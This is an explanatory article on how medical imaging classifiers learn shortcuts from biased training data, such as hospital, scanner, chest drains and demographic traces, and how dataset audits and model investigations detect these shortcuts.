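# Bias from training data in medical imaging AI, and whether explanation methods can detect it

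## How an imaging model learns a shortcut

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an image of a patient (an X-ray, a brain scan, a photograph of a mole, a slide of stained tissue) and outputs a judgement about disease. Developers supply thousands of images with their recorded diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs match those diagnoses, without anyone writing diagnostic rules. The outputs come to depend on whatever in the images best predicts the diagnosis. This usually includes signs of the disease, but it can also include the make of the scanner, a letter in the corner of the film, or faint traces of the patient's sex or race, if these are correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

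A model that depends on such cues can do well in testing and then fail at another hospital, or fail one group of patients more often than another. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find out what a model's output depends on before anyone uses the model on patients. A common tool is the heat map, a coloured overlay on the image. How well heat maps and newer explanation methods work is disputed.

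### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for each image, and people usually read the score as a probability of disease. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters on chest X-rays. Training repeats one cycle many times. The network scores a batch of labelled images, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an optimiser shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The labels are the only guidance in this cycle, and no step refers to lungs or tumours.

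A network with that many parameters could memorise its training images, so developers hold some images back. They randomly divide the collection into a training set, a smaller tuning set, which many papers call the validation set, and a test set used only at the end. Zech and colleagues used 70%, 10% and 20%, and kept each patient's images in the same set. An internal test uses images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from a hospital or other source that supplied none of it.

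To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a decision threshold, often 0.5, above which the model's answer counts as "diseased". Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms, so both figures depend on the threshold. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of melanoma classifiers, leaves that choice to a medical professional and for this reason relies mainly on the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing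 gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to score healthy images higher than diseased ones.

### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of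 white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on pictures with the original layout can't show which of these rules it has learned.

Geirhos and colleagues point to the training procedure to explain why the network learned position when shape would have worked as well. The usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and the usual optimisers favour simple functions. More data of the same kind does not help much, since it contains the same correlation.

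Medical imaging researchers often use "shortcut" to mean the cue itself, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so it fails when the setting changes. Three kinds of bias in the data matter here. Demographic bias occurs when a patient group is under-represented or when group and label are correlated, either of which can lead to unequal errors. Site bias is a correlation between disease labels and the hospital, scanner, protocol or image processing. Label bias means systematic errors in the recorded diagnoses, and these errors may differ between patient groups or sites.

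Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) stress in their tutorial, *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, that performance figures do not reflect label bias. If doctors systematically miss a disease in women, the test labels contain the same misses as the training labels, and a model that repeats them is scored as correct.

### A model that reads only the hospital

An example of site bias could involve two hospitals that pool their chest X-rays, each contributing 1,000 images. Hospital A took 60% of its images from patients with a disease, and Hospital B took 10% of its images from patients with the same disease. The hospitals use different scanners, and the difference is visible in every image. Suppose a network learns to recognize this difference and nothing else.

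Doing so lowers its training loss. A network that used no information from the images would do best to score every image at the overall disease rate, 0.35, which gives an average loss of 0.65 under the standard loss function, cross-entropy. Scoring every image from A at 0.6 and every image from B at 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.5, the network then labels everyone at A diseased and everyone at B healthy.

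| | Diseased | Healthy | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (all labelled diseased) | 600 | 400 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Hospital B (all labelled healthy) | 100 | 900 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Both together | 700 | 1,300 | 75% | 86% | 69% | 0.77 |

The AUC is the share of diseased-healthy patient pairs that the model ranks correctly, counting each tie as half. There are 700 × 1,300 = 910,000 such pairs. In 540,000 of them, the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 330,000, both patients are from the same hospital and tie. The model ranks the remaining 40,000 incorrectly. The AUC is therefore (540,000 + 165,000) / 910,000, or about 0.77. Within either hospital, the AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so the model cannot distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones at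 the same hospital.

A random fifth of the images, held back as a test set, contains about 120 diseased and 80 healthy patients from A, and 20 diseased and 180 healthy from B. Apart from sampling variation, the model's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC on this set match the bottom row of the table. Testing on held-back images can expose a model that has memorised its training images, but this one has memorised none. Its rule holds for new patients as long as they come from A and B in the same proportions. At a third hospital whose images look like B's, the model gives every patient a score of 0.1 and finds no disease. If 300 of 1,000 patients there are ill, it misses all 300, but its accuracy is still 70%.

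Real models seldom ignore the disease completely, and a partial shortcut is harder to notice. Suppose the network also learns one real sign of disease, a haze in the lung that appears in 60% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. Haze alone gives an AUC of 0.70 at A, at B and in the pooled data. If the network combines haze with hospital in the way that minimises the loss, a patient with haze scores 0.82 at A and 0.25 at B, while a patient without it scores 0.43 at A and 0.05 at B. The AUC is still 0.70 within each hospital but rises to 0.85 on the pooled test set. A developer who compared this model with the haze-only model on that test set would pick the one with the shortcut, even though it is no better at recognising disease and, at the usual threshold, classifies every patient at B as healthy.

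The hospital can be legitimate information, since doctors at A also expect more disease than doctors at B, and they are right to. But a doctor who moves to another hospital can revise that expectation, whereas the network has tied it to how a scanner's images look. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, base their whole account of shortcuts on this point. Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that about 60% of patients who score 0.6 are ill. If disease rates differ between two recognisable groups, a well-calibrated model has to start from a different rate in each.

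Kina and Petersen's experiment used pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around the lung, and the chest drain, a tube that treats it. In the training X-rays, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the other patients. They then tested a standard network. Its AUC was 0.995 when diseased patients had drains and healthy ones had none, but 0.23 when the pattern was reversed, so the network mostly ranked healthy patients with a drain above sick patients without one. The hospital-only model above would score 1 and 0 on the equivalent tests. When they adjusted the scores so that patients with and without drains started from the same disease rate, the AUC was 0.73 on both tests. This suggests that the network had also learned real signs of disease, but that the drain had outweighed them. The test set had only 100 images, but the gap between the original scores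 is far too wide for that to explain it. They also found the drain's influence in a classifier built on a foundation model, a large network that its developers had already trained on a broad collection of images.

Disease rates in real data can be as uneven as those of A and B. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list the rates in four large public chest X-ray collections. Fluid around the lung appears in 40% of the images in one and 6% in another, and pneumothorax ranges from 0.3% to 9.3%. The researchers compared models trained on one collection with models trained on that collection plus a second, testing on both collections and measuring accuracy separately for the diseased and healthy patients of each hospital. In 43% of the settings, the extra data lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, even though it came from one of the hospitals in the test. In 37 of those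 47 settings, accuracy rose for patients whom a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for those it would misclassify, as expected if the models had started to use the hospital. In the pooled pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, a real counterpart to the table, ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

An external test at the third hospital would have exposed the hospital-only model. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) could confirm such a test in only 173 of the 705 studies they reviewed for *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*. External tests can also miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains may pass at a new hospital and still be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet.

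### The hope for heat maps

A heat map scores each part of an image by its supposed influence on the model's output and shows the scores as colours over the image. Different algorithms produce different scores, but they all appeal for the same reason, which is that they might make a shortcut visible. If hospitals A and B differed by a text label in the corner of the film, the heat map for the hospital-only model should highlight the corner and not the lungs. A radiologist could then see at a glance that something was wrong, without data from a third hospital or any knowledge of statistics. There were encouraging precedents outside medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe two well-known ones: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another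 that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals.) Anyone can identify a tag or snow on sight, but much of the later argument is about cues that can't be identified so easily.

### Presence, reliance and discovery

Research on shortcuts addresses three questions: whether the image contains the cue, whether the model relies on it, and whether a person who does not suspect the cue can discover it. A study that answers one question often gets credit for answering another.

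To learn whether images contain a cue, researchers usually train a second classifier to predict it, for instance to name the hospital from the X-ray. They can also run this check on the disease model's internal values, where success shows that the model encodes the cue but not that its diagnosis depends on it. Petersen and colleagues explain that a cue can be predictable from a model's outputs just because it correlates with disease. In the two-hospital example, even if a perfect disease detector made no use of the scanner, someone who saw its outputs could guess "A" for each diseased patient and "B" for each healthy one and be right 1,500 times out of 2,000, because disease is more common at A. However, if a model barely encodes an attribute, it cannot be relying on it much.

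A model relies on a cue if changing the cue changes the model's output. If someone could give an X-ray from B the look of A's scanner without altering the patient's anatomy, a jump in the score from 0.1 to 0.6 would show that the model relies on the scanner's look. Changing the cue this way is simple for a text label but hard for anything spread across the whole image. Petersen and colleagues count demographic traces among these diffuse cues and consider them especially hard to investigate or visualise.

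Discovery is the hardest of the three to study, because researchers who run an experiment generally know what the cue is. Developers in practice have no list of cues to check. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images by hand to notice that two departments of one hospital used scanners from different makers, and that one department's files had inverted colours. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that people mostly read heat maps one image at a time and assume that a human can see the shortcut. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. Even if a heat map correctly marked the regions involved, they would look ordinary to a clinician.

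## Audits of datasets: where demographic, site and label bias enter

A dataset audit examines the images, recorded diagnoses and patient information, usually before anyone trains a model on them. It can show which patients are missing and which cues correlate with disease, and therefore which shortcuts a model might learn. Age and sex are the easiest to audit because they are often in the files, while site bias and label bias take more work to find.

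### Missing and undocumented patients

Research on chest X-rays relies heavily on public datasets. *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 that were available in February 2021, the largest with 371,858 images. Nineteen reported some demographic information, and 17 reported it for each image, which developers need to compare a model's errors between groups. All 19 gave patients' ages and 18 gave their sex, but only two gave race or ethnicity and only one gave insurance status. In the 13 datasets with a readily available split by sex, men made up 55.2% of patients on average and outnumbered women in eight.

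A later press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025), gave the share of the 23 collections that reported race or ethnicity as 17%. The review's own count is 2 of 23, or 8.7%. Seventeen percent of 23 is four, the number of collections that reported no demographics at all, so the release may have confused the two figures. Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, then described the 17% as a share of study participants, although the review's figures are for collections.

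Datasets that record race can still lack it for many patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* uses five public chest X-ray datasets, of which only MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert, from Stanford, include race. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance status only for patients who were admitted to intensive care. About 100,000 X-rays, from people seen only in the emergency department, lack both. Comparing racial groups in MIMIC-CXR therefore leaves out many patients who were probably less ill.

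Some patient groups and regions are poorly represented in medical imaging datasets. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) combines seven collections with 816,183 X-rays, and the only collection devoted to children supplies 9,125 of them, about 1%. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of AI articles from 2015 to 2019 which found that US data for imaging models came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 states.

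Skin datasets are worse documented. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found 21 open collections with 106,950 images. Only about 2% of the images had a recorded skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and only 11 were recorded as type V or VI. Images in the largest public source, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, come disproportionately from European and Australian patients with types I to III, according to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 review. Newer collections document skin tone better. MILK10k, for example, has skin-tone labels, which allowed *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (2026) to compare groups. But the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and *Algorithmic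 Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites work that questions its validity and repeatability in fairness studies.

The dermatology review also found that sick patients are over-represented. Melanomas make up 2% to 5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess in practice, but 30% to 50% of the images in most test sets. Even if its error rates stay the same, a classifier's positive results will therefore be correct less often in practice than in testing. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of melanomas and 20% of harmless lesions would be right about three-quarters of the lesions it flags if 40% of all lesions were melanomas, but only about one in six if 4% were.

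In *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2021) identified 94 open datasets containing 507,724 eye images. They judged the reporting of age, sex and ethnicity to be poor even in aggregate. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* is a narrower review, covering models that detect optic nerve swelling. Seven of the included studies used training data from several ethnic groups, and two of those gave a full breakdown.

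These counts show where a developer cannot check for unequal errors. The size of those errors depends on the model, so researchers have to measure it separately.

### Traces of the scanner, the ward and the laboratory

Every step between the patient and the stored image can leave evidence in the image. Hospital staff use a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, usually with the beam passing from front to back. This makes the heart look larger than it does on a standard film, which is taken from back to front. The image therefore contains evidence that someone had already judged the patient too ill to move. Such a cue can predict disease within a single hospital, so training on data from only one hospital does not remove it.

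Image processing adds further differences between sites. The manufacturer's software adjusts contrast and sharpness, and hospitals or dataset curators may crop, compress or resize the files. RSNA reports that Yi and colleagues have since recommended sharing raw images without institution-specific processing. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* includes the scanner's brand and model, the imaging protocol, the view and the hospital among the details they recommend recording. Without these records, an auditor has to look for differences by eye, as Zech and colleagues did.

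On tissue slides, the trace of the site comes largely from the laboratory. Technicians cut a thin section of tissue, stain it and scan the slide. They usually use a purple dye for cell nuclei and a pink one for the rest. Laboratories differ in their dyes, section thickness and scanners, so their images differ in colour and fine texture.

The best-known audit of these differences concerns The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection that many research groups have used to train models to predict survival or genetic mutations from slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues studied more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. They found that survival, mutations and tumour stage differed substantially between the hospitals that had submitted the tissue. They also trained networks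 to identify the hospital from the slide, and the networks did so easily, even after the colours were standardised, which is the usual precaution.

As with hospitals A and B, splitting the slides at random would hide a model's use of these differences. Howard and colleagues instead kept all of a hospital's slides in the same part, and used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to choose a split in which the outcome was about equally common in each part. For several outcomes, models scored higher with the random split than with this one. This gap is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the fact that the hospital is easy to identify. Real differences between hospitals' patients might still explain some of the gap, because they would make any model's task harder at a new site.

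Site and demographic bias can also overlap. Hospitals in TCGA served different populations, and the researchers found that a network could infer patients' ethnicity from the hospital signature. A model that seems to predict ancestry from tissue may therefore be relying on how a laboratory stained the slides.

### Errors in the recorded diagnosis

According to *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, software extracted the labels in three of the largest chest X-ray collections from radiologists' written reports. The collections are MIMIC-CXR (371,110 images), CheXpert (224,316) and the US National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14 (112,120). Labelling 700,000 X-rays by hand would be very expensive, but the software makes mistakes. For example, one MIMIC-CXR report mentions pneumonia only to rule it out, and the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia anyway.

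Random labelling errors mostly add noise, but labelling errors can also be systematic. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give the hypothetical case of labelling software that reads English reports better than Spanish ones. Patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals would then have less accurate labels, and those hospitals' scanners would leave their own traces in the images. A network could learn to associate these traces with the label errors, which would turn label bias into a site-based shortcut.

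A label that accurately records a doctor's diagnosis is still wrong if the doctor missed the disease. To find such errors, an auditor needs a measurement that does not depend on the doctor's judgement. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that narrows the airways, a breathing test can measure the obstruction. Mamary and colleagues (2018) used this measurement and found racial and gender disparities in underdiagnosis at every level of severity. X-ray datasets seldom include such a measurement, so their label bias can go unnoticed.

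Even a careful expert may be using a scale that misses part of the disease. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Black patients report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same grade, and one explanation was that the additional pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* by training a network to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the radiologist's grade, from the same knee X-rays. The racial gap in pain shrank by 9% when they compared patients with equal radiologists' grades, and by 43% when they compared patients with equal network scores. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

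This suggests that the X-rays show painful changes that the scale does not measure, and that these changes are more common in the disadvantaged groups. The 43% is not conclusive by itself, since a network that recognised race from the X-ray could narrow the gap without detecting anything wrong with the knee. Still, the study shows that a model trained to reproduce the standard grades could agree perfectly with radiologists and yet rate disadvantaged patients' knees as healthier than they are.

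### Why the remedy depends on the cause

A gap in label rates between groups can have different causes. Suppose that 20% of the men and 12% of the women in an X-ray collection have a positive label. A smaller share of the women may have had the disease, which Jones and colleagues call a disparity in prevalence. Or 20% of both groups may have had it and doctors missed two in five of the women's cases, which they call a disparity in annotation. Their third type is a disparity in presentation, where the same disease looks different in different groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that doctors diagnose later, so that its disease looks more severe on the X-ray.

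A common remedy for uneven data is resampling, which here would mean repeating the women's positive images until they, too, made up 20%. This is reasonable if fewer women in the collection had the disease and the developer expects the rates to be equal where the model will be used. If doctors missed cases, resampling helps little. Among 1,000 women, 80 who were ill would still be labelled "healthy" in the training set, and the network would still learn to give a woman a lower score than a man with the same signs of disease. Correcting this requires relabelling the images. If women's disease looks different because they were X-rayed at another stage, neither resampling nor relabelling adds the missing images.

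Jones and colleagues derive the three types from a definition of an unbiased dataset. They divide the content of an image into signs of disease, X_Z, and traces of the patient's group, X_A. With Y as the label, a dataset is unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

Once the signs of disease are known, traces of a patient's group add no information about the label, unless group membership affects who has the disease, how it looks or how it is labeled. In each of these cases, ordinary training can teach a model to use the traces because they help predict the label.

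Using these differences is not always wrong. For each type, Jones and colleagues describe one case where the difference is legitimate and one where it is unfair.

| What differs between groups | Legitimate case | Unfair case | Remedy for the unfair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older patients | Unequal access to skin clinics affects who is in the data | More data, resampling, or training that removes group information |
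| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of tissue density | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later in the disease | Better data; no general method is known |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels reports in one language less accurately | Relabelling by consistent rules |

Removing group information from a model can remedy an unfair difference between groups, but it can do harm when the difference is legitimate. One method is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the model's internal values, and the model is penalised when the prediction is correct. Applied to age in brain scans, this would make a model worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease, because age is a real risk factor. Jones and colleagues suggest that it may even be necessary to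 give the model the patient's age directly.

Jones and colleagues also argue that the data alone cannot distinguish legitimate differences from unfair ones. As a rough guide, they propose imagining an unbiased setting in which the model would be used and asking whether the difference would still exist there. Answering this takes clinical knowledge and ethical judgement, so a purely statistical audit cannot do it. Real datasets can contain several of these differences at once, and they knew of no method for images that could preserve the legitimate ones while removing the others.

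The knee study does not fit their scheme well. Radiologists could apply the Kellgren-Lawrence scale with perfect consistency and still miss knee changes that it leaves out. Relabelling by the same rules would not help. Pierson and colleagues instead changed what the network was trained to predict.

An auditor can sometimes measure how much one cause contributes to a difference between datasets. Disease rates differ widely between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, whose patients are on average 47 and 60 years old. Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, recalculated the rates as if both datasets had the same mix of ages and sexes. Age and sex explained roughly 25% to 40% of the differences, depending on the disease. The rest could reflect sicker patients, different reasons for taking an X-ray or different labelling, which this method cannot separate.

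### G-AUDIT: scoring each recorded attribute

Most audits start with a suspicion about a particular attribute, usually a demographic one. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026) describes G-AUDIT, a method that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. G-AUDIT instead scores every recorded attribute of a dataset, including those that describe the equipment, on the same two measures.

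The first is utility, meaning how much the attribute reveals about the label. G-AUDIT measures it by mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the previous section's two-hospital example, knowing the hospital lowered the best achievable loss from 0.65 to 0.50. The difference of 0.15 is the mutual information between hospital and disease, in natural-logarithm units. Utility therefore measures how much a network could gain in training from the attribute alone. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the score for chance, since an attribute with many categories will partly match the labels by accident. Calculating utility requires only the table of labels and attributes, not the images.

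The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers divide the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one, and have it predict the attribute for the images in the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the true values.

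As in the two-hospital example, a network could guess the hospital just by recognising the disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the diseased and the healthy patients, so that the label cannot help a network guess the hospital. They omit this step when the label is a consequence of the data, as when a model predicts death from intensive-care records, because splitting the patients by outcome could then create associations that do not otherwise exist.

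An attribute can become a shortcut only if it scores high on both how well it predicts the disease label and how easily it can be detected in the image. The network's only input is the image, so it cannot use an attribute that is undetectable there, even one that predicts the label well. Using an attribute that is obvious in the image but unrelated to the label does not lower the training loss, so training does not favor it.

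The researchers applied the method to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to separate malignant from benign lesions. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
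| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the image stand out, although neither is related to cancer. Drenkow and colleagues interpret image size as a stand-in for the camera or the clinic. They had resized all images to the same dimensions before the analysis, so the networks must have recovered the original size from other traces. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how such a pattern can arise. If one clinic treats mainly patients at high risk of skin cancer, another has a general practice, and the two use different cameras, then the camera predicts cancer.

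To find out how much a utility as small as 0.05 could affect a model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the label, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images that a network could easily detect. They varied how closely the mark agreed with the label, trained a classifier at each level of agreement, and tested the classifiers on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as image size and year, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper bound for the real attributes, since it assumes perfect detectability and a complete reversal of the correlation.

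In *Data AUDIT* (2023), the method's developers tested an earlier version more directly by comparing its scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models. They found that the scores reliably identified artefacts that biased the models, including nearly imperceptible ones. This is good evidence that utility and detectability are the right things to measure, at least for cues that someone has recorded.

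G-AUDIT cannot score a cue that nobody has recorded. In ICT&Health's example, one clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion, but the attributes in the ISIC audit do not include rulers. Drenkow and colleagues' claim that their procedure would automatically detect known shortcuts such as chest drains is too optimistic unless the dataset records which patients had a drain. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert have a "support devices" label, but it also covers other equipment.

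A model might still do badly on dark skin even though skin colour had zero utility, because utility measures only correlation with the label. If just one image in a thousand showed dark skin, but the cancer rate were the same for all skin colours, the utility of skin colour would still be zero. The score also cannot distinguish a real difference in disease from a difference in how doctors record it, because G-AUDIT takes the labels as given.

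One attribute can also stand in for another. In a separate audit of medical notes, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

High scores on both measures are a reason to investigate a model, and Drenkow and colleagues present them as hypotheses. For the skin images, they also trained a classifier to detect malignancy, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict the year each image was collected from the classifier's internal values. The predictions had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.98 out of 1. The classifier therefore encoded the year, but this does not show that it relied on the year when judging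 a lesion.

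## Investigations of models that read the scanner, the hospital or the marker

A dataset audit can suggest shortcuts, but researchers have to investigate the trained model to find out whether it has learned any of them. The best-known investigations concern models for pneumonia, hip fracture, pneumothorax, skin cancer and COVID-19. Researchers discovered the shortcuts in different ways, and heat maps helped with only some of them.

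### Pneumonia and the hospital system

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the 2018 preprint of the pneumonia study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

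The internal figure is misleadingly high, which makes the result at the new hospitals look like a failure. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Networks trained on only one of these sources did about as well on images from that source (0.802 and 0.750, respectively). Pooling the data therefore did not make the network better at telling sick patients from healthy ones within a hospital. Most of the apparent gain came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, as in the two-hospital example.

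To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The rise is strong evidence that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the two Indiana figures have overlapping margins of error.

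The heat maps in this study explained a different network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital. This network was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated the NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A map of these scores would highlight most of the image. The researchers had to subtract the average score from each map to make one spot stand out, the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

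Later accounts give the token a larger role than this evidence supports. DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes a pneumonia model that inferred the hospital from such markers. The maps show that the token helped a network identify the hospital, although most other parts of the image would have worked as well. They do not show what the pneumonia network used, and they did not reveal the scanner differences that Zech and colleagues found by hand.

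### Discoveries without heat maps

Some of the same researchers then studied hip fractures in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018). They combined 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai with records about each patient and scan. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Similar models identified the scanner perfectly and predicted whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

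To see whether the fracture model relied on such details, the researchers kept the test set's 207 fracture images and varied the fracture-free ones. At each step, they chose a similar number of fracture-free images from patients who more closely resembled the fracture patients.

| How the researchers chose the fracture-free images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
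| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other details of care | 0.52 |

A developer who checked only age and sex would not have found the problem. When patients with and without fractures were matched on all the recorded details, the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had been detecting fractures indirectly, through those details.

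The model was also weak. The researchers had shrunk the X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels and trained only a final layer on top of a network already trained on everyday photographs. With this setup, the model may have missed thin fracture lines. They repeated the test on a model that a team in Adelaide had trained on sharper images of the hip joint alone, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer details to match on in that test, but the result suggests that a fracture model does not have to depend on shortcuts.

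Some of the details are legitimate evidence, since a recent fall makes a fracture more likely. But the doctor usually knows about the fall already. Badgeley and colleagues warn that if the model's score also reflects the fall, the doctor may count the same evidence twice.

Matching requires detailed records, which public datasets seldom include. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needed only a radiologist and a list of a model's mistakes. The model was a standard network for detecting 14 conditions, trained on ChestX-ray14. The radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80%. The AUC was 0.87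 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for the more dangerous cases without one.

Earlier knowledge of problems in the ChestX-ray14 dataset partly prompted this discovery. Luke Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who labelled the drains, had written about them in a 2017 blog post, which Zech and colleagues cite for how often drains appear in the dataset's pneumothorax images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a method that requires less prior knowledge. They sorted the pneumothorax images into clusters by the network's internal values and compared the error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. A person still has to look at the clusters and work out what their images have in common, and the method did not separate the known subgroups in a dataset of bone X-rays.

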